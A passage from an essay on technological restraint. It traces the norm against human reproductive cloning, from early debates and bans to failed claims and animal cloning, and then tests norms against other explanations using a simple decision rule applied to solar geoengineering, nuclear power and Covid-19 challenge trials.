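| Rhesus macaque, standard method | 484 | 96 | 1 | 0 |
| Rhesus macaque, replaced placenta | 11 | 7 | 1 | 1 |

A single birth is too little to estimate a success rate from, although one success in eleven looks like a large improvement. In humans, the method would also raise a new ethical problem, because every attempt would use up a second embryo that could have become someone else. Based on the evidence from monkeys, anyone who tried to clone a human today would need many eggs and many women willing to carry the embryos, and should expect most of the pregnancies to fail.

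### How the norm formed

Biologists were cloning frogs in the 1950s, and speculation about cloning people soon followed. In 1966 the Nobel-winning geneticist Joshua Lederberg defended cloning as a way to improve the human race. Two Protestant theologians responded in opposite ways. Paul Ramsey feared that cloning would turn procreation, which he thought Christians should receive as a gift, into the manufacture of people to a specification. Joseph Fletcher welcomed it as a way to avoid leaving a child's genes to chance. In 1982 the philosopher Ruth Chadwick examined and rejected the main objections, including that cloning was unnatural and that it would violate a child's right to be unique.

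In Tegmark's account, scientists and the public discussed cloning in the 1970s and found it disgusting. This leaves out the people who defended cloning and makes it sound as if the bans soon followed. Some countries prohibited reproductive cloning before Dolly (Greely 2020, *‘A real mystery’*), but many of the laws came in the few years after her birth became public. The earlier debate did not settle the question, but it may have helped by giving people arguments to use in 1997.

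*Nature* published the Dolly paper on 27 February 1997. Five days later, President Clinton barred federal agencies from funding human cloning in his *Memorandum on the Prohibition on Federal Funding for Cloning of Human Beings* (1997). He warned against "trying to play God" and asked privately funded researchers to stop as well. According to the Associated Press, he admitted that the government was not funding any such work. But the moratorium made his disapproval public before anyone had a cloning project to defend.

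#### Safety

Clinton had also asked the National Bioethics Advisory Commission, a panel of eighteen advisers, for a report. In June, its *Recommendations of the Commission* (1997) called any attempt to create a child by nuclear transfer "morally unacceptable" at that time. The members could all agree on this because the technique was unsafe. They had heard other objections, such as that a cloned child might have a weaker sense of individuality or that cloning could lead to eugenics, but thought these needed more debate. They left open whether the country should one day permit cloning or ban it permanently.

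Their proposals reflected that uncertainty. They asked private laboratories and clinics to observe the funding moratorium voluntarily, and professional societies to declare that any attempt would be irresponsible and unprofessional. They also wanted Congress to pass a ban that would expire after three to five years unless legislators renewed it. Clinton (1997) sent Congress a bill to ban creating a person by nuclear transfer, with a further review to follow, but the bill did not become law.

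By 2002, much more evidence from animals had strengthened the safety argument. In one sheep experiment that the National Academies tabulated, researchers transferred eighty cloned embryos and obtained fourteen live lambs. Seven died within thirty hours, and three were alive when the researchers published. Cloned calves were sometimes born too large, with lungs that did not inflate or malformed joints.

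The National Academies' *Scientific and Medical Aspects of Human Reproductive Cloning* (2002) concluded that cloning a person would be dangerous and would probably fail. The panel deliberately left the ethics to others. It recommended a ban, with a review of the science within five years. The ban was to be reconsidered only if new evidence showed that the procedure was likely to be safe and effective, and a national debate favoured another look. The safety requirements included showing that cloned animals, including monkeys, had no more abnormalities than children born through existing fertility treatment. More than twenty years later, cloned monkeys still fall far short of that standard.

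The panel also considered whether disapproval alone would be enough to prevent human cloning. Its members, who were scientists, believed that no responsible scientist or doctor was likely to clone a human being. But some organisations had already said that they would, and private fertility clinics, which federal rules did not cover, had much of the necessary technology. The panel did not expect any voluntary system to be completely effective, so it preferred a law with heavy penalties, even though the informal norm against cloning had wide support among scientists.

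#### Repugnance

Leon Kass, a physician and biochemist at the University of Chicago, thought that safety was the wrong reason for a ban. He testified to Clinton's commission in March 1997, then expanded his testimony into a magazine essay and later a law-review article, *The Wisdom of Repugnance* (Kass 1998). His central claim is that disgust is in some cases "the emotional expression of deep wisdom, beyond reason's power fully to articulate it". He compares cloning with incest and cannibalism. Most people cannot give a complete argument against incest, but he thinks it would be absurd to conclude from this that their revulsion has no authority. He thinks the same should hold for revulsion at the idea of a cloned child.

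A problem for Kass's argument is that disgust has often been wrong. Many people were indignant about the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation, and most of them, or their children, came to accept it. Kass needs some way to tell wise repugnance from the kind that fades, and if he has one, that test supports his conclusion, rather than the disgust itself. His defenders could reply that a feeling may still be a useful warning while people look for the reason behind it. That reply supports delay and further thought much more strongly than it supports a permanent ban.

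Repugnance may matter more as a cause of the norm than as an argument for it. A person who finds cloning disgusting has no reason to change their mind when success rates rise. Kass became chairman of President Bush's Council on Bioethics, which unanimously recommended a ban on cloning to produce children in July 2002 (Congressional Research Service 2002). The council's executive director points out in the Center for Bioethics and Human Dignity's *To Clone or Not to Clone* that the council's case, unlike those of the two earlier panels, did not depend on the current state of the technology.

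The 1997 commission and the National Academies asked for a "not yet" norm, whereas Kass and his council wanted a "never" norm. Both groups could support the same ban as long as cloning stayed dangerous, but the coalition would probably split if cloning became safe.

#### The claim that cloning was inevitable

In January 1998 Richard Seed, a Chicago physicist, announced that he intended to clone people and said that human cloning was inevitable. Others made similar announcements over the next few years, including the Italian fertility doctor Severino Antinori and the Raelians, a religious movement whose members believe that extraterrestrials created life on Earth. These people were trying to break the norm but may have strengthened it, because a promise to clone people can make a rule against cloning look necessary. *Legal and Ethical Approaches to Stem Cell and Cloning Research (2021)* lists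 the projects of Antinori and the Raelians, along with Dolly, among the events that moved governments to act.

### The case for permitting cloning

Supporters of cloning start from reproductive freedom. Someone who produces no eggs or sperm could have a genetically related child by cloning, and the state does not usually ask people to justify having children. Clinton's commission accepted some "arguably compelling cases" for cloning, and said that the state should limit such a private choice only if the benefits to society clearly outweighed the loss of freedom.

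Supporters of reproductive cloning also have answers to the standard objections. Identical twins share their genes without losing their individuality, so sharing genes cannot be wrong in itself. If making a child in a laboratory is playing God, then so is ordinary fertility treatment. Parents might burden a cloned child with expectations, but parents of every kind do this. The safety objection is the strongest, and most supporters accept it for now, but they see it as a reason to improve the technique before using it.

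Opponents reasonably reply that expectations could harm a clone. The child would grow up knowing how another person with the same genes had looked and aged, and perhaps how that person had died. The parents would know this too, and may have chosen those genes because of it. Twins begin life together, so neither grows up with this knowledge of the other. No one knows how much harm it would do, because no such child is available to ask.

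Häyry and Takala (2025), in *Pure Cloning*, try to clarify the debate by distinguishing two kinds of cloning that people often confuse. "Pure" cloning copies a person's genes without changing them, while "impure" cloning also alters them, for example to make the child healthier or more intelligent. Much of the fear about cloning, such as the fear of a genetically enhanced upper class, is about alterations and does not apply to pure cloning. Tegmark's remark about cloning people and improving their DNA also confuses the two.

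Häyry and Takala argue that, with enhancement set aside, the remaining objections to cloning also count against other ways of having children. No child, cloned or not, consents to being born. They point out that almost everyone in the debate, for or against cloning, assumes that creating new people is good. Without that assumption, they conclude, people probably should use these arguments against reproduction in general, whereas most writers would take the parallel as a defence of cloning. Few readers will go that far, but opponents who rely on consent or on the risk of a bad life still have to explain why their objection applies only to cloning.

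Opponents could answer that cloning adds something distinctive, such as the choice of a known set of genes. The disagreement is now about whether that is enough, and it may persist. In an earlier article, *Philosophical Arguments for and Against Human Reproductive Cloning*, Häyry (2003) concluded that philosophers could produce persuasive arguments on either side but none that would convince everybody. The norm against cloning has survived without such an argument, as has the taboo on chemical weapons, on Price's account.

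### The treaty that states could not agree on

International condemnation came quickly. In November 1997 the member states of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted a declaration on the human genome that described reproductive cloning as a practice contrary to human dignity that states should not permit. The declaration is not legally binding. In 1998 the Council of Europe, a European organisation separate from the European Union, added a protocol against human cloning to its convention on human rights and biomedicine. The protocol is a treaty and binds the countries that ratify it, so there is some binding international law against cloning, but it is regional.

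A worldwide treaty against human reproductive cloning looked achievable. In August 2001 France and Germany asked the UN General Assembly to consider one, and hardly any government wanted to defend the practice. Lorenzi reported in *Ban reproductive cloning, scientists urge UN* that sixty-three science academies, many from developing countries, had urged the UN to ban such cloning.

The academies added the condition that states continue to allow research cloning, in which scientists make a cloned embryo and take stem cells from it after four or five days, without ever placing it in a uterus. The first steps are the same as in reproductive cloning. Researchers hoped to grow replacement tissue that a patient's immune system would accept. People who regard an embryo as a human being considered research cloning worse than cloning a baby, because it created a life in order to destroy it. The United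 States and a group of mainly Catholic countries therefore wanted a treaty against all human cloning, and feared that a narrower one would make research cloning look acceptable. Countries that permitted the research, including Britain, would not sign a treaty that prohibited it.

Neither side would settle the part they agreed on and leave the rest for later. After almost four years, the General Assembly gave up on a treaty and instead adopted the non-binding United Nations Declaration on Human Cloning on 8 March 2005. It calls on states to prohibit all forms of human cloning "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life". Governments can read this as a ban on all human cloning or as allowing research cloning, depending on whether they think research cloning respects human dignity.

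The vote was 84 to 34, with 37 abstentions. The dispute was about embryos in laboratories, so the 34 votes against don't show that those countries were willing to see people cloned. The episode shows that near-universal agreement on a norm may not be enough for a treaty. States had to decide where the prohibition should begin, and they agreed only on the last step, the cloning of a person.

### Which countries have banned it

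Fewer countries ban reproductive cloning than talk of a universal taboo suggests. The Center for Public Integrity's *Dim Chance for Global Cloning Ban* cited a UNESCO count of fewer than thirty countries that had outlawed it, out of the 191 the UN then recognised, even though nearly all 191 said it should be illegal. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Human Cloning Policies* later put the number at about 46, still less than a quarter of all countries. Those it names include Britain, France, Germany, India, Japan, Russia and South Korea.

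The group campaigns for stricter control of genetic technologies. Its count is undated, so the true number is probably higher by now. Its list does not include China, for example, which criminalized implanting a cloned human embryo in 2021. A country without a statute may also control cloning in other ways, such as by licensing fertility clinics. Still, Greely, a law professor at Stanford, wrote in 2020 that many countries had never banned human reproductive cloning.

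The United States is the most striking example of a country without a national ban. Members of both parties introduced bills after Dolly, but none became law, as The New Atlantis recounts. In July 2001 the House of Representatives passed a ban on all human cloning, including the cloning of embryos for research. The Senate deadlocked because one large minority of senators would not accept a bill that prohibited research cloning, and another would not accept one that allowed it. The President's Council on Bioethics was also divided over research cloning. Its members unanimously opposed cloning to produce children, but the Congressional Research Service records that they voted only 10 to 7 for a four-year moratorium on cloning for research.

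Federal law therefore restricts only the use of federal money. The New Atlantis' *Appendix* on state laws, from 2015, lists seven states that clearly prohibited both kinds of cloning and ten that prohibited cloning to produce children but permitted it for research. The Food and Drug Administration has claimed since 1998 that anyone who wanted to clone a person would need its permission. This is a real obstacle, but Congress has never enacted a prohibition. Much of the restraint in the country with the largest private biotechnology industry has therefore had to come from professional disapproval and general medical regulation.

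The New Atlantis' *Ethics, Recent Developments, and the Case for Action*, which argues for a ban, describes consistent and overwhelming opposition to cloning children in American polls and broad agreement between the parties. It also concedes that cloning a child is not part of any respectable research agenda. That may be one reason legislators felt able to leave the matter unresolved despite this opposition.

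### A false alarm, a fraud and a business

In December 2002 Clonaid, a company the Raelians had founded, announced the birth of a cloned girl called Eve. A laboratory could easily have checked the claim by comparing the child's DNA with that of the woman she was supposed to be a copy of, much as the Roslin team had done with Dolly. Clonaid never allowed an independent test, and nobody has produced evidence that the child existed.

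Many governments and scientists condemned Clonaid's announcement before they knew whether it was true, which is some evidence of how people would react to a cloned child. The episode provides little evidence about whether the norm can survive a real violation. Clonaid had no standing among scientists to lose, and it gained worldwide publicity from the claim.

Woo Suk Hwang, a South Korean veterinary scientist, was a much more serious figure. In 2004 and 2005 he reported in *Science* that his team had cloned human embryos and obtained stem cells from them. An investigation at Seoul National University found that he had fabricated the results, and the journal retracted both papers in January 2006. Hwang had claimed to have done research cloning, which many countries allow, and his colleagues had celebrated him for it. They turned on him because of the fabrication and because he had obtained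 eggs unethically, some of them from junior members of his team. The scandal was therefore not a breach of the norm against cloning humans, though people sometimes mention it as one.

The fraud affected the norm mainly by changing what people thought was possible. Human cloning briefly seemed to have arrived, until the evidence was discredited. Scientists did not have solid proof until 2013 that nuclear transfer could produce human embryos good enough to yield stem cells. Hwang went back to cloning animals. He is a co-author of *Impact of co-transfer of embryos produced by somatic cell nuclear transfer using* (Son, Jeong and colleagues, 2022), which describes cloning a Tibetan mastiff and a toy poodle and lists some authors based in Abu Dhabi.

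Animal cloning has meanwhile become an ordinary business. Companies in the United States, South Korea, China, Argentina and several other countries will clone a customer's dog or cat, according to Novak and colleagues. Others copy polo horses, rodeo bulls, cattle with good meat, camels for beauty contests and dogs that are good at finding drugs. There is also a black market. One cloner produced an argali, a large wild sheep that conservationists had earlier failed to clone, to supply illegal trophy hunting.

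This trade shows how narrow the norm is. The norm has not stopped people from improving the technique, training specialists or selling the service, and it leaves human embryo research to each country's own rules. It resembles a ban on mirror life that covers only the living cell. People have kept to the limit on human cloning so far, but their work is getting closer to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that the debate on human reproductive cloning seems to have ended, and that routine cloning of other mammals gives reason to expect that somebody will eventually clone a human.

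### Does a cloned child exist?

Tegmark is right that nobody meets human clones on the street, but this would be true even if a few existed. A cloned child would look like any other child. Someone who knew the donor might notice a resemblance, but people expect children to resemble their relatives. Only a DNA comparison with the donor would show that the child was a clone, and nobody would think to ask for one.

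No one has verified the birth of a cloned human, though Clonaid and others have claimed one without offering proof. Scientists have cloned human embryos, and they have produced live cloned macaque monkeys. Two years after the macaques became public, Greely wrote that he found it a mystery that nobody had announced an effort to make a cloned baby after the work with human embryos. Either the norm or a simple lack of demand could explain the silence.

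These facts support a fairly strong inference that no cloned child exists anywhere. The Shanghai team used 21 surrogates to get two healthy monkeys from fetal cells, and got no survivors from adult cells with 42 surrogates. A human project with similar results would involve dozens of women as surrogates or egg donors, many miscarriages and probably some newborn deaths. It would be hard to keep all the women and their doctors quiet for years. The inference would weaken if the technique improved, because a clinic that needed only three or four women could keep the secret much more easily.

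It is harder to be confident that nobody has tried. The National Academies expected that any attempt would most likely fail, and a small attempt that failed early would leave no child and perhaps no record except of an unsuccessful fertility treatment. We would therefore see no clones whether everyone had obeyed the norm or a few people had broken it and failed.

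## Testing whether the norm or something else stopped the technology

Showing that a norm stopped the cloning of children, or any other technology, requires showing that somebody would have gone ahead without the norm.

### The rival explanations

A technology may be missing because it does not work, because few people want it, or because something else does the same job better. The law may also forbid it, or its builder may be unable to capture enough of its value. Value capture is the share of a technology's total benefit that goes to whoever builds it. Under each explanation, people would respond differently when circumstances change.

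| Explanation | What we should see if it is right |
|---|---|
| It did not work | People try and fail, and more try once the technique improves |
| Few wanted it | Hardly anyone offers to pay, even where it is legal |
| A substitute existed | Interest falls when the substitute arrives |
| The law forbade it | Work moves abroad, or starts after repeal |
| The builder could not capture the value | Firms stay out until a government pays them |
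| The norm held | People with the means, a motive and legal permission refuse, or work in secret |

The best evidence comes from periods when one of these factors changed and the others stayed much the same. Such periods are rare, partly because the factors affect each other. Legislators often ban a technology because the public already condemns it, so a law that stops the work may be an effect of the norm. Disapproval can also keep a technology from working by depriving its developers of money and skilled people.

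### A decision rule

A simple rule helps to keep the explanations apart. It is only an illustration, and nobody has fitted it to data. Suppose that an actor proceeds with a technology if

**p × s × V > C + q × (L + R)**

Here p is the chance that the technology succeeds, and V is the total value it would then add beyond the best substitute. The actor captures a share s of that value. C is the cost of the attempt, and q is the chance that others detect it. If they do, the actor pays a legal penalty L and suffers a loss of standing R, which includes lost grants, customers and colleagues. V, C, L and R are all measured in money.

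The norm appears directly only in R. It makes the difference when the expected gain is large enough to outweigh the cost and the legal risk, but not large enough to outweigh the disgrace as well:

**C + q × L < p × s × V ≤ C + q × (L + R)**

Suppose a clinic would spend $3 million on a forbidden procedure, with a 50% chance of being caught and fined $2 million. Its expected cost is $4 million, so it goes ahead if it expects to earn $5 million. If being caught would also mean a loss of standing worth $4 million, the expected cost rises to $6 million, and the clinic stays out because of the norm. The norm would make no difference to a clinic that expected to earn $3.5 million, which would stay out anyway, or to one that expected $10 million, which would still go ahead.

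The rule leaves out people who refuse because they think the act is wrong, without calculating whether it is worthwhile. Under a taboo in the full sense, most actors refuse this way. The rule also has to be applied to each actor separately, because R can be very different for a respected hospital and a wealthy recluse, and a single actor who finds the technology worthwhile is enough to end the restraint.

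### Cloning

For more than fifteen years after Dolly, p alone was low enough to explain why there were no cloned children. Greely (2020) recalls in *Human reproductive cloning* that Shoukhrat Mitalipov's team in Oregon used more than 15,000 monkey eggs in its cloning attempts. The team obtained stem cells from cloned monkey embryos in 2007 but never produced a baby monkey. It took another six years to clone human embryos that survived long enough to yield stem cells.

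Several people were ready to break the norm during those years. Richard Seed said he would produce three pregnancies with clones before 2002, and Scientific American reported that he had attracted a skilled reproductive scientist from China but seemed to lack the other resources he needed. The fertility doctors Severino Antinori and Panayiotis Zavos both claimed to have started such pregnancies, but neither announced a birth. When the US Food and Drug Administration stopped work at Clonaid's laboratory in West Virginia, the company moved to the Bahamas. These people had accepted the disgrace, and at least one group had found a way round the law. As far as anyone knows, they still failed, which suggests that the technique was the obstacle.

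Technical failure does not so easily explain why nobody announced an attempt to clone a human after January 2018, when the Shanghai team reported its cloned macaques. Success in humans then seemed possible, though unlikely, the laws had hardly changed, and pet cloning had made the technique more familiar. If technical failure had been the only obstacle, the macaque result should have led would-be cloners to try again. One reply is that by 2018 everybody knew how difficult cloning was, whereas Seed and his contemporaries could still believe it would be easy.

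#### Failure rates and cost

Jose Cibelli, a cloning researcher, told Business Insider that making a cloned embryo is not technically difficult, but that anyone who went further would hurt the baby or the woman carrying it. Business Insider puts the usual success rate for cloning mammals at 10% to 20%, well above the average that Novak and colleagues found, though the two figures may measure different things.

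No one has published a price for cloning a person. The Shanghai team used 42 surrogates for its clones of adult cells. At $100,000 per surrogate pregnancy, a figure assumed only for illustration, an attempt with that many surrogates would cost $4.2 million before paying for eggs or staff, and would probably produce no living child. That would rule out almost every infertile couple, but not a billionaire.

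#### Demand and alternatives

Infertile couples also had better options than cloning. In 1998, the year after the world heard about Dolly, 25% of American IVF cycles using a patient's own fresh eggs ended in a live birth, according to the National Academies report. Couples without usable eggs or sperm can turn to a donor. For them, cloning would add only a genetic link to the child, which is worth much less than having a child at all.

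Aaron Levine, a bioethicist at Georgia Tech, predicted that human cloning would disappear. *Cloning for medicine* (Le Roux, 2016) quotes him as saying that there is not "ultimately enough demand" and that other methods can do most of what cloning can. By then, researchers had largely switched from research cloning to induced pluripotent stem cells, because these need no eggs or embryos. Researchers make them by returning ordinary adult cells to an embryo-like state. The new cells could not help anyone who wanted a cloned child, but they drew money and talent away from the work most likely to make reproductive cloning practical.

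Greely is less sure that the demand for human cloning has gone. Parents still lose children and may want them back, ambitious scientists still hope for fame, and there are more egocentric billionaires than before, some openly pursuing immortality. A clone could exist even if only a few of these people acted.

Opinion polls measure disapproval better than demand. In May 2026, 86% of Americans told Gallup that cloning humans was morally wrong and 9% called it acceptable. The figures in 2001 were 88% and 7%, and acceptance has never risen above 16%. This steady opposition is good evidence that a norm exists. But 9% of American adults is more than twenty million people, and a clinic would need only a few customers.

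Pet cloning shows that a business can survive this kind of disapproval. In the same 2026 poll, 64% said that cloning animals was wrong, yet companies sell cloned pets. The obstacle at first was commercial. Genetic Literacy Project's *A skeptical view of the still far-fetched idea of human cloning* (2025) describes the start-up Genetic Savings & Clone, which tried to sell cloned cats and dogs in the mid-2000s and failed. Later firms found enough customers to stay open, although Greely describes their markets as not huge. The comparison with human cloning is limited because a larger majority opposes human cloning, and the death of a cloned puppy does not lead to a criminal investigation.

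Embryo editing is a closer comparison, because it also breaks a long-standing taboo about making children. NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) reports that Origin Genomics in New York is testing gene editors on donated embryos, even though creating a baby from an edited embryo is illegal in the United States. Preventive, in San Francisco, is doing similar work. Origin's chief executive, Cathy Tie, points to the hundreds of millions of people with inherited diseases. Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* reports that others at a 2025 meeting in Berkeley were interested in smarter and stronger children. Investors have entered this field, which has a large potential market, despite stigma and an American ban. The small market for reproductive cloning is therefore probably part of the reason they have stayed out of it.

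Some companies do see uses for human cloning that stop short of producing a child. Clonell Therapeutics, a South Korean firm, advertises "human cloning" as a source of replacement cells. It insists in *Would You Clone Yourself for a Cure?* (2026) that it will never place an embryo in a surrogate. In March 2026 MIT Technology Review reported that the founder of R3 Bio, a Californian start-up, had pitched "brainless clones" as back-up human bodies. The company categorically denies this, according to Silicon Canals. Clonell's disclaimer and R3 Bio's denial suggest that both companies expect to suffer if people associate them with cloning humans, which is some evidence that R is still large.

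Tegmark's claim that cloners could have made a great deal of money is therefore doubtful for cloning alone, though it is more plausible for improving people's DNA, the other half of his example. The norm probably mattered most for respected scientists and clinics, who have the skill to raise p and the most standing to lose. Without their help, an eccentric with money is unlikely to succeed. But the evidence does not show that many of these scientists and clinics wanted to clone anyone.

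### Solar geoengineering

Cloning is a weak test because the temptation to pursue it may have been small. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, looked for cases where the temptation was large. Its *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* summarises three studies by its researcher Jeffrey Heninger, on geoengineering, nuclear power and human challenge trials.

Solar geoengineering means cooling the Earth by reflecting sunlight into space. The most discussed method is spraying fine particles into the stratosphere. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) puts the direct cost at $1–10 billion a year and the global benefit at roughly $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century. Side effects such as weaker solar power and possibly poorer crop growth might cost up to another $100 billion a year. On these figures the benefit is at least a hundred times the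 direct cost, but no country has tried solar geoengineering.

The decision rule shows why that ratio proves little. If V is $1 trillion a year, the low estimate, and the technology is certain to work (p = 1), an actor with a 0.1% share gains $1 billion a year. That at best covers the cost, so we don't need a norm to explain the actor's restraint. An actor with a 10% share gains $100 billion a year and keeps at least $90 billion after costs. If that actor still holds back, we need a norm or some other very strong deterrent to explain it. The break-even share lies between 0.1% and 1%, depending on the cost.

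Most real actors are near the lower end. Heninger estimates that a large country would gain about $10 billion a year from geoengineering, after costs, compared with its present climate policies. With V at $1 trillion, that is a share of 1.1% to 2%. A coastal city could lose more to floods than geoengineering costs, but it could build levees for the same money or less. The largest oil companies earn $10–25 billion a year and might want to protect their market, but they would risk a backlash, and Heninger judges their net benefit marginal. Only large countries have a clear reason to proceed. A deterrent worth a little over $10 billion a year would stop them, and fear of a dispute with a neighbour over failed rains might be enough.

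The benefit is also disputed. Breakthrough Journal's *Why I Oppose Solar Geoengineering* argues that climate change has so far had only marginal consequences for human societies, which would make V smaller today. *Who's Ready to Think About Blocking Out the Sun?* (Kaufman 2025) reports that more than 40 experts warned that geoengineering was extremely unlikely to work and likely to be dangerous. They thought particles in the stratosphere could alter atmospheric circulation and warm northern Eurasia in winter. If they are right, p is far below 1, and caution needs much less explanation.

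Governments also lose little by delaying deployment, because most of the benefit lies decades ahead and the particles would act within months or years. But this does not explain why there has been so little research, which costs almost nothing compared with deployment and would show whether the technology was a viable option.

The evidence for a norm against research is much better. Before 2006 scientists published only one or two papers a year on geoengineering, and Heninger describes a taboo against writing them. In 2006 the atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen published one, and by 2009 there were more than fifty a year. The technology and the law changed little in those three years, but an eminent scientist had made the subject acceptable. Growing concern about climate change might account for part of the increase, though hardly for all of it.

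Disapproval continued to block outdoor experiments. Heninger counts two attempts to test stratospheric particles between 2010 and March 2023, and neither went ahead. Most climate scientists opposed the idea, the UN's climate panel did not recommend experiments, and public funders seem to have followed their lead. When a project did get funding, environmental groups worked with indigenous organisations to persuade advisory committees and governments to stop it. Opponents then cited the lack of evidence that geoengineering was safe, but one reason for that lack was that they had blocked the experiments. In terms of the decision rule, the norm kept everyone's estimate of p low by preventing work that might have raised it.

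Opponents also argue against deploying the technology because countries might then stop cutting emissions, and because no international body exists to govern it. Heninger finds that neither reason is enough to explain why it has not been deployed. Countries already do not cut emissions the way a rational planner would, and large countries often pursue their own interests where international law is unclear.

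#### Developments since 2023

Harvard researchers called off a balloon test in Sweden in 2021 after protests from the Saami Council and environmental groups, and they abandoned the whole project in 2024. That year the city council of Alameda, California, also halted an experiment on brightening clouds over the sea. Since 2022, a group of academics has campaigned for an international non-use agreement under which governments would refuse to fund or deploy the technology, grant patents on it or allow outdoor experiments.

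Private companies were less inhibited. Make Sunsets, an American start-up, releases balloons filled with sulphur dioxide, in quantities far too small to affect the climate, and sells "cooling credits" to pay for them. Stardust, a more ambitious company, raised $60 million in 2025 to develop particles and equipment that it hopes governments will buy. Disapproval hinders a start-up much less than it hinders a Harvard professor, because a start-up needs only investors, not the goodwill of colleagues and committees. Both companies are also trying to solve the problem of value capture, Make Sunsets by selling credits and Stardust by finding a government customer.

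Some American states have since made geoengineering illegal, including Tennessee in 2024 and Florida in 2025. Scientists' disapproval of geoengineering had little to do with these laws. Many of their supporters believe in "chemtrails", the false theory that aircraft are already spraying the public with chemicals. The laws will make the norm harder to study, because a company that stays out of Florida may now just be avoiding prosecution.

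Opinion among scientists and funders is also shifting. Kaufman found some scientists becoming more open to solar geoengineering as climate forecasts worsened. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency agreed in 2025 to fund small outdoor experiments. It also pays for political studies, including part of the work behind Möller and Young's *Why we need to explore conflict and competition around solar geoengineering*. The Carnegie Endowment's *Geoengineering* (2025) judged existing governance systems unfit for the task, and scientists quoted by CleanTechnica (2026) warned of poorly planned, uncoordinated injections with no governance framework. The norm has delayed research by years, but we don't yet know whether it would restrain a government that had decided it needed to cool its territory.

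### Nuclear power

No international norm forbids nuclear power. France gets about 70% of its electricity from it, and China and India are each building ten or more reactors. But several other rich democracies have turned against it, and comparing countries helps to separate the effect of disapproval from that of cost.

The nuclear study, also called *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), estimates that the United States forgoes $16 billion a year by making new plants too expensive. Heninger supposes that better regulation could make nuclear electricity $20 per megawatt-hour cheaper than electricity from coal. The country uses about 4 billion megawatt-hours a year, so moving 20% of that from coal to nuclear would save $16 billion. Total electricity sales are about $400 billion a year. The switch would also avoid about 20,000 premature deaths a year from air pollution and about $30 billion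 of climate damage.

Much of that benefit goes to people who breathe cleaner air, not to the company that builds the reactor. The $16 billion also depends on replacing coal, and Heninger finds almost no direct saving from replacing natural gas. Between 2010 and 2022, coal fell from 45% to 20% of American electricity, while gas rose from 24% to 40%. A utility that wanted to close a coal plant had a cheap substitute in gas, which largely explains its lack of interest in reactors.

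Before gas became cheap, regulation was the main obstacle to nuclear power. American reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. The regulator kept tightening its safety rules, sometimes while plants were under construction. Heninger is unsure whether activists intended this result or the regulator had no incentive to keep costs down.

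Costs can also rise where the state strongly supports nuclear power. ITIF's *Lessons From France's Nuclear Program* (2025) describes the Flamanville 3 reactor, which took 17 years to reach the grid and cost between €13.2 billion and €23.7 billion, depending on who did the accounting. The report attributes this to an overcomplicated design, poor organisation and a loss of industrial skill. Observers of a similar failure in the United States might have blamed the anti-nuclear movement. But builders lose skill when they stop building. South Korea builds reactors for about a quarter of the American cost, and AI Impacts argues that opposition in many countries slowed the learning that would have made plants cheaper. If so, part of C is a delayed effect of disapproval.

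Germany and Italy are clearer examples of people giving up something valuable. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Angela Merkel's government decided to close reactors that were already running, so construction costs were no longer relevant. Heninger cites an estimate that shutting about half of them added $1.6 billion a year in operating costs and $1.8 billion in climate damage, and caused 1,100 additional deaths a year. The gain from less waste and a lower risk of accidents was worth about $0.2 billion. In Italy, 94% of voters rejected new reactors in a 2011 referendum. Public disapproval caused both decisions, which show that a society may accept large losses to avoid a technology it fears. But the disapproval took effect through governments and ballots, so these cases do not show that a society would accept such losses without law.

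### Human challenge trials

In a human challenge trial, researchers give volunteers a vaccine and then deliberately expose them to the disease. In an ordinary trial, researchers have to wait until enough participants catch it by chance. During the Covid-19 pandemic, researchers used ordinary trials, and nobody ran a challenge trial until regulators had approved several vaccines.

AI Impacts (2023) estimates the losses from the delay. The final trials for the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines took four months, and challenge trials might have taken two. Heninger takes an estimate that the pandemic cost the United States $10–22 trillion, spreads it evenly over 25 months, and assumes challenge trials would have saved two of them. This gives a loss of $0.8–1.8 trillion and 90,000 to 110,000 lives. When he instead compares deaths before and after the vaccine, he gets 20,000 lives. Prindle Institute's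 *Medical Challenge Trials* cites another study, which estimated that challenge trials would save one to eight months and 720,000 to 5.76 million years of life.

The two-month saving depends on researchers having been able to finish their preparations by July 2020. They would have had to produce the virus to a medical standard, find a dose that caused only mild illness, and set up isolation units. Heninger says this usually takes 12 to 18 months and could take as few as eight. Even a team that started in January 2020 would have had only six months, so some of the delay he attributes to ethics may have been unavoidable.

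There were enough volunteers, since 38,000 people in 166 countries offered to take part in a challenge trial. The companies also had a financial motive. Heninger thinks that Pfizer or Moderna could have made billions of dollars in additional profit by selling its vaccine two months earlier. An additional profit of $5 billion would have been between 0.3% and 0.6% of the benefit to the United States. That would probably have covered the cost of a trial, which needs only dozens of volunteers. The AI Impacts summary treats the profit as less certain, because demand for vaccines was not changing very quickly.

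The approval system was the main thing that stopped the companies. In the United States, a research ethics board must approve a trial before it starts, and the Food and Drug Administration decides whether the results are good enough to license a vaccine. Congress created the boards in 1974 after a series of scandals, including hepatitis experiments on mentally disabled children. A board can expect public blame if somebody dies in a trial it approved, but it gets little credit for a trial that saves lives. Researchers cannot appeal against its decisions. The boards had no share in the trillion dollars, so the money gave them no reason to approve a trial.

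This arrangement gives a norm more force than disapproval alone could, because the people who decide whether the work may proceed are not those who would profit from it. But the norm never prohibited challenge trials. Researchers ran at least 60 of them between 1970 and 2018, and Gavi's *Mixed Lessons from Intentionally Infecting People with Covid-19* reports that they are still running them. A review board could refuse or delay a particular trial while the method remained acceptable.

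In all three studies, the total value at stake is much larger than what a single actor could expect to gain. AI Impacts considers this the biggest reason to doubt that the cases show strong resistance to temptation, since any one actor might have gained closer to $10 billion than $1 trillion. The evidence that disapproval had an effect is most convincing for geoengineering research, where it worked mostly without law, and for challenge trials, where it worked through legally required review.

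### Choosing the examples

Judging each case correctly is not enough if the cases are an unrepresentative sample. People can make this mistake in either direction.

Maas bases the warning about overlooking real restraint on a long list of abandoned technologies in Verfassungsblog. States considered or began about 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. Edward Teller, the physicist who promoted the hydrogen bomb, planned a ten-gigaton weapon, about 670,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. It never got past the design stage. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up radiological weapons that would have spread "death dust". Maas thinks there are probably more cases that nobody documented.

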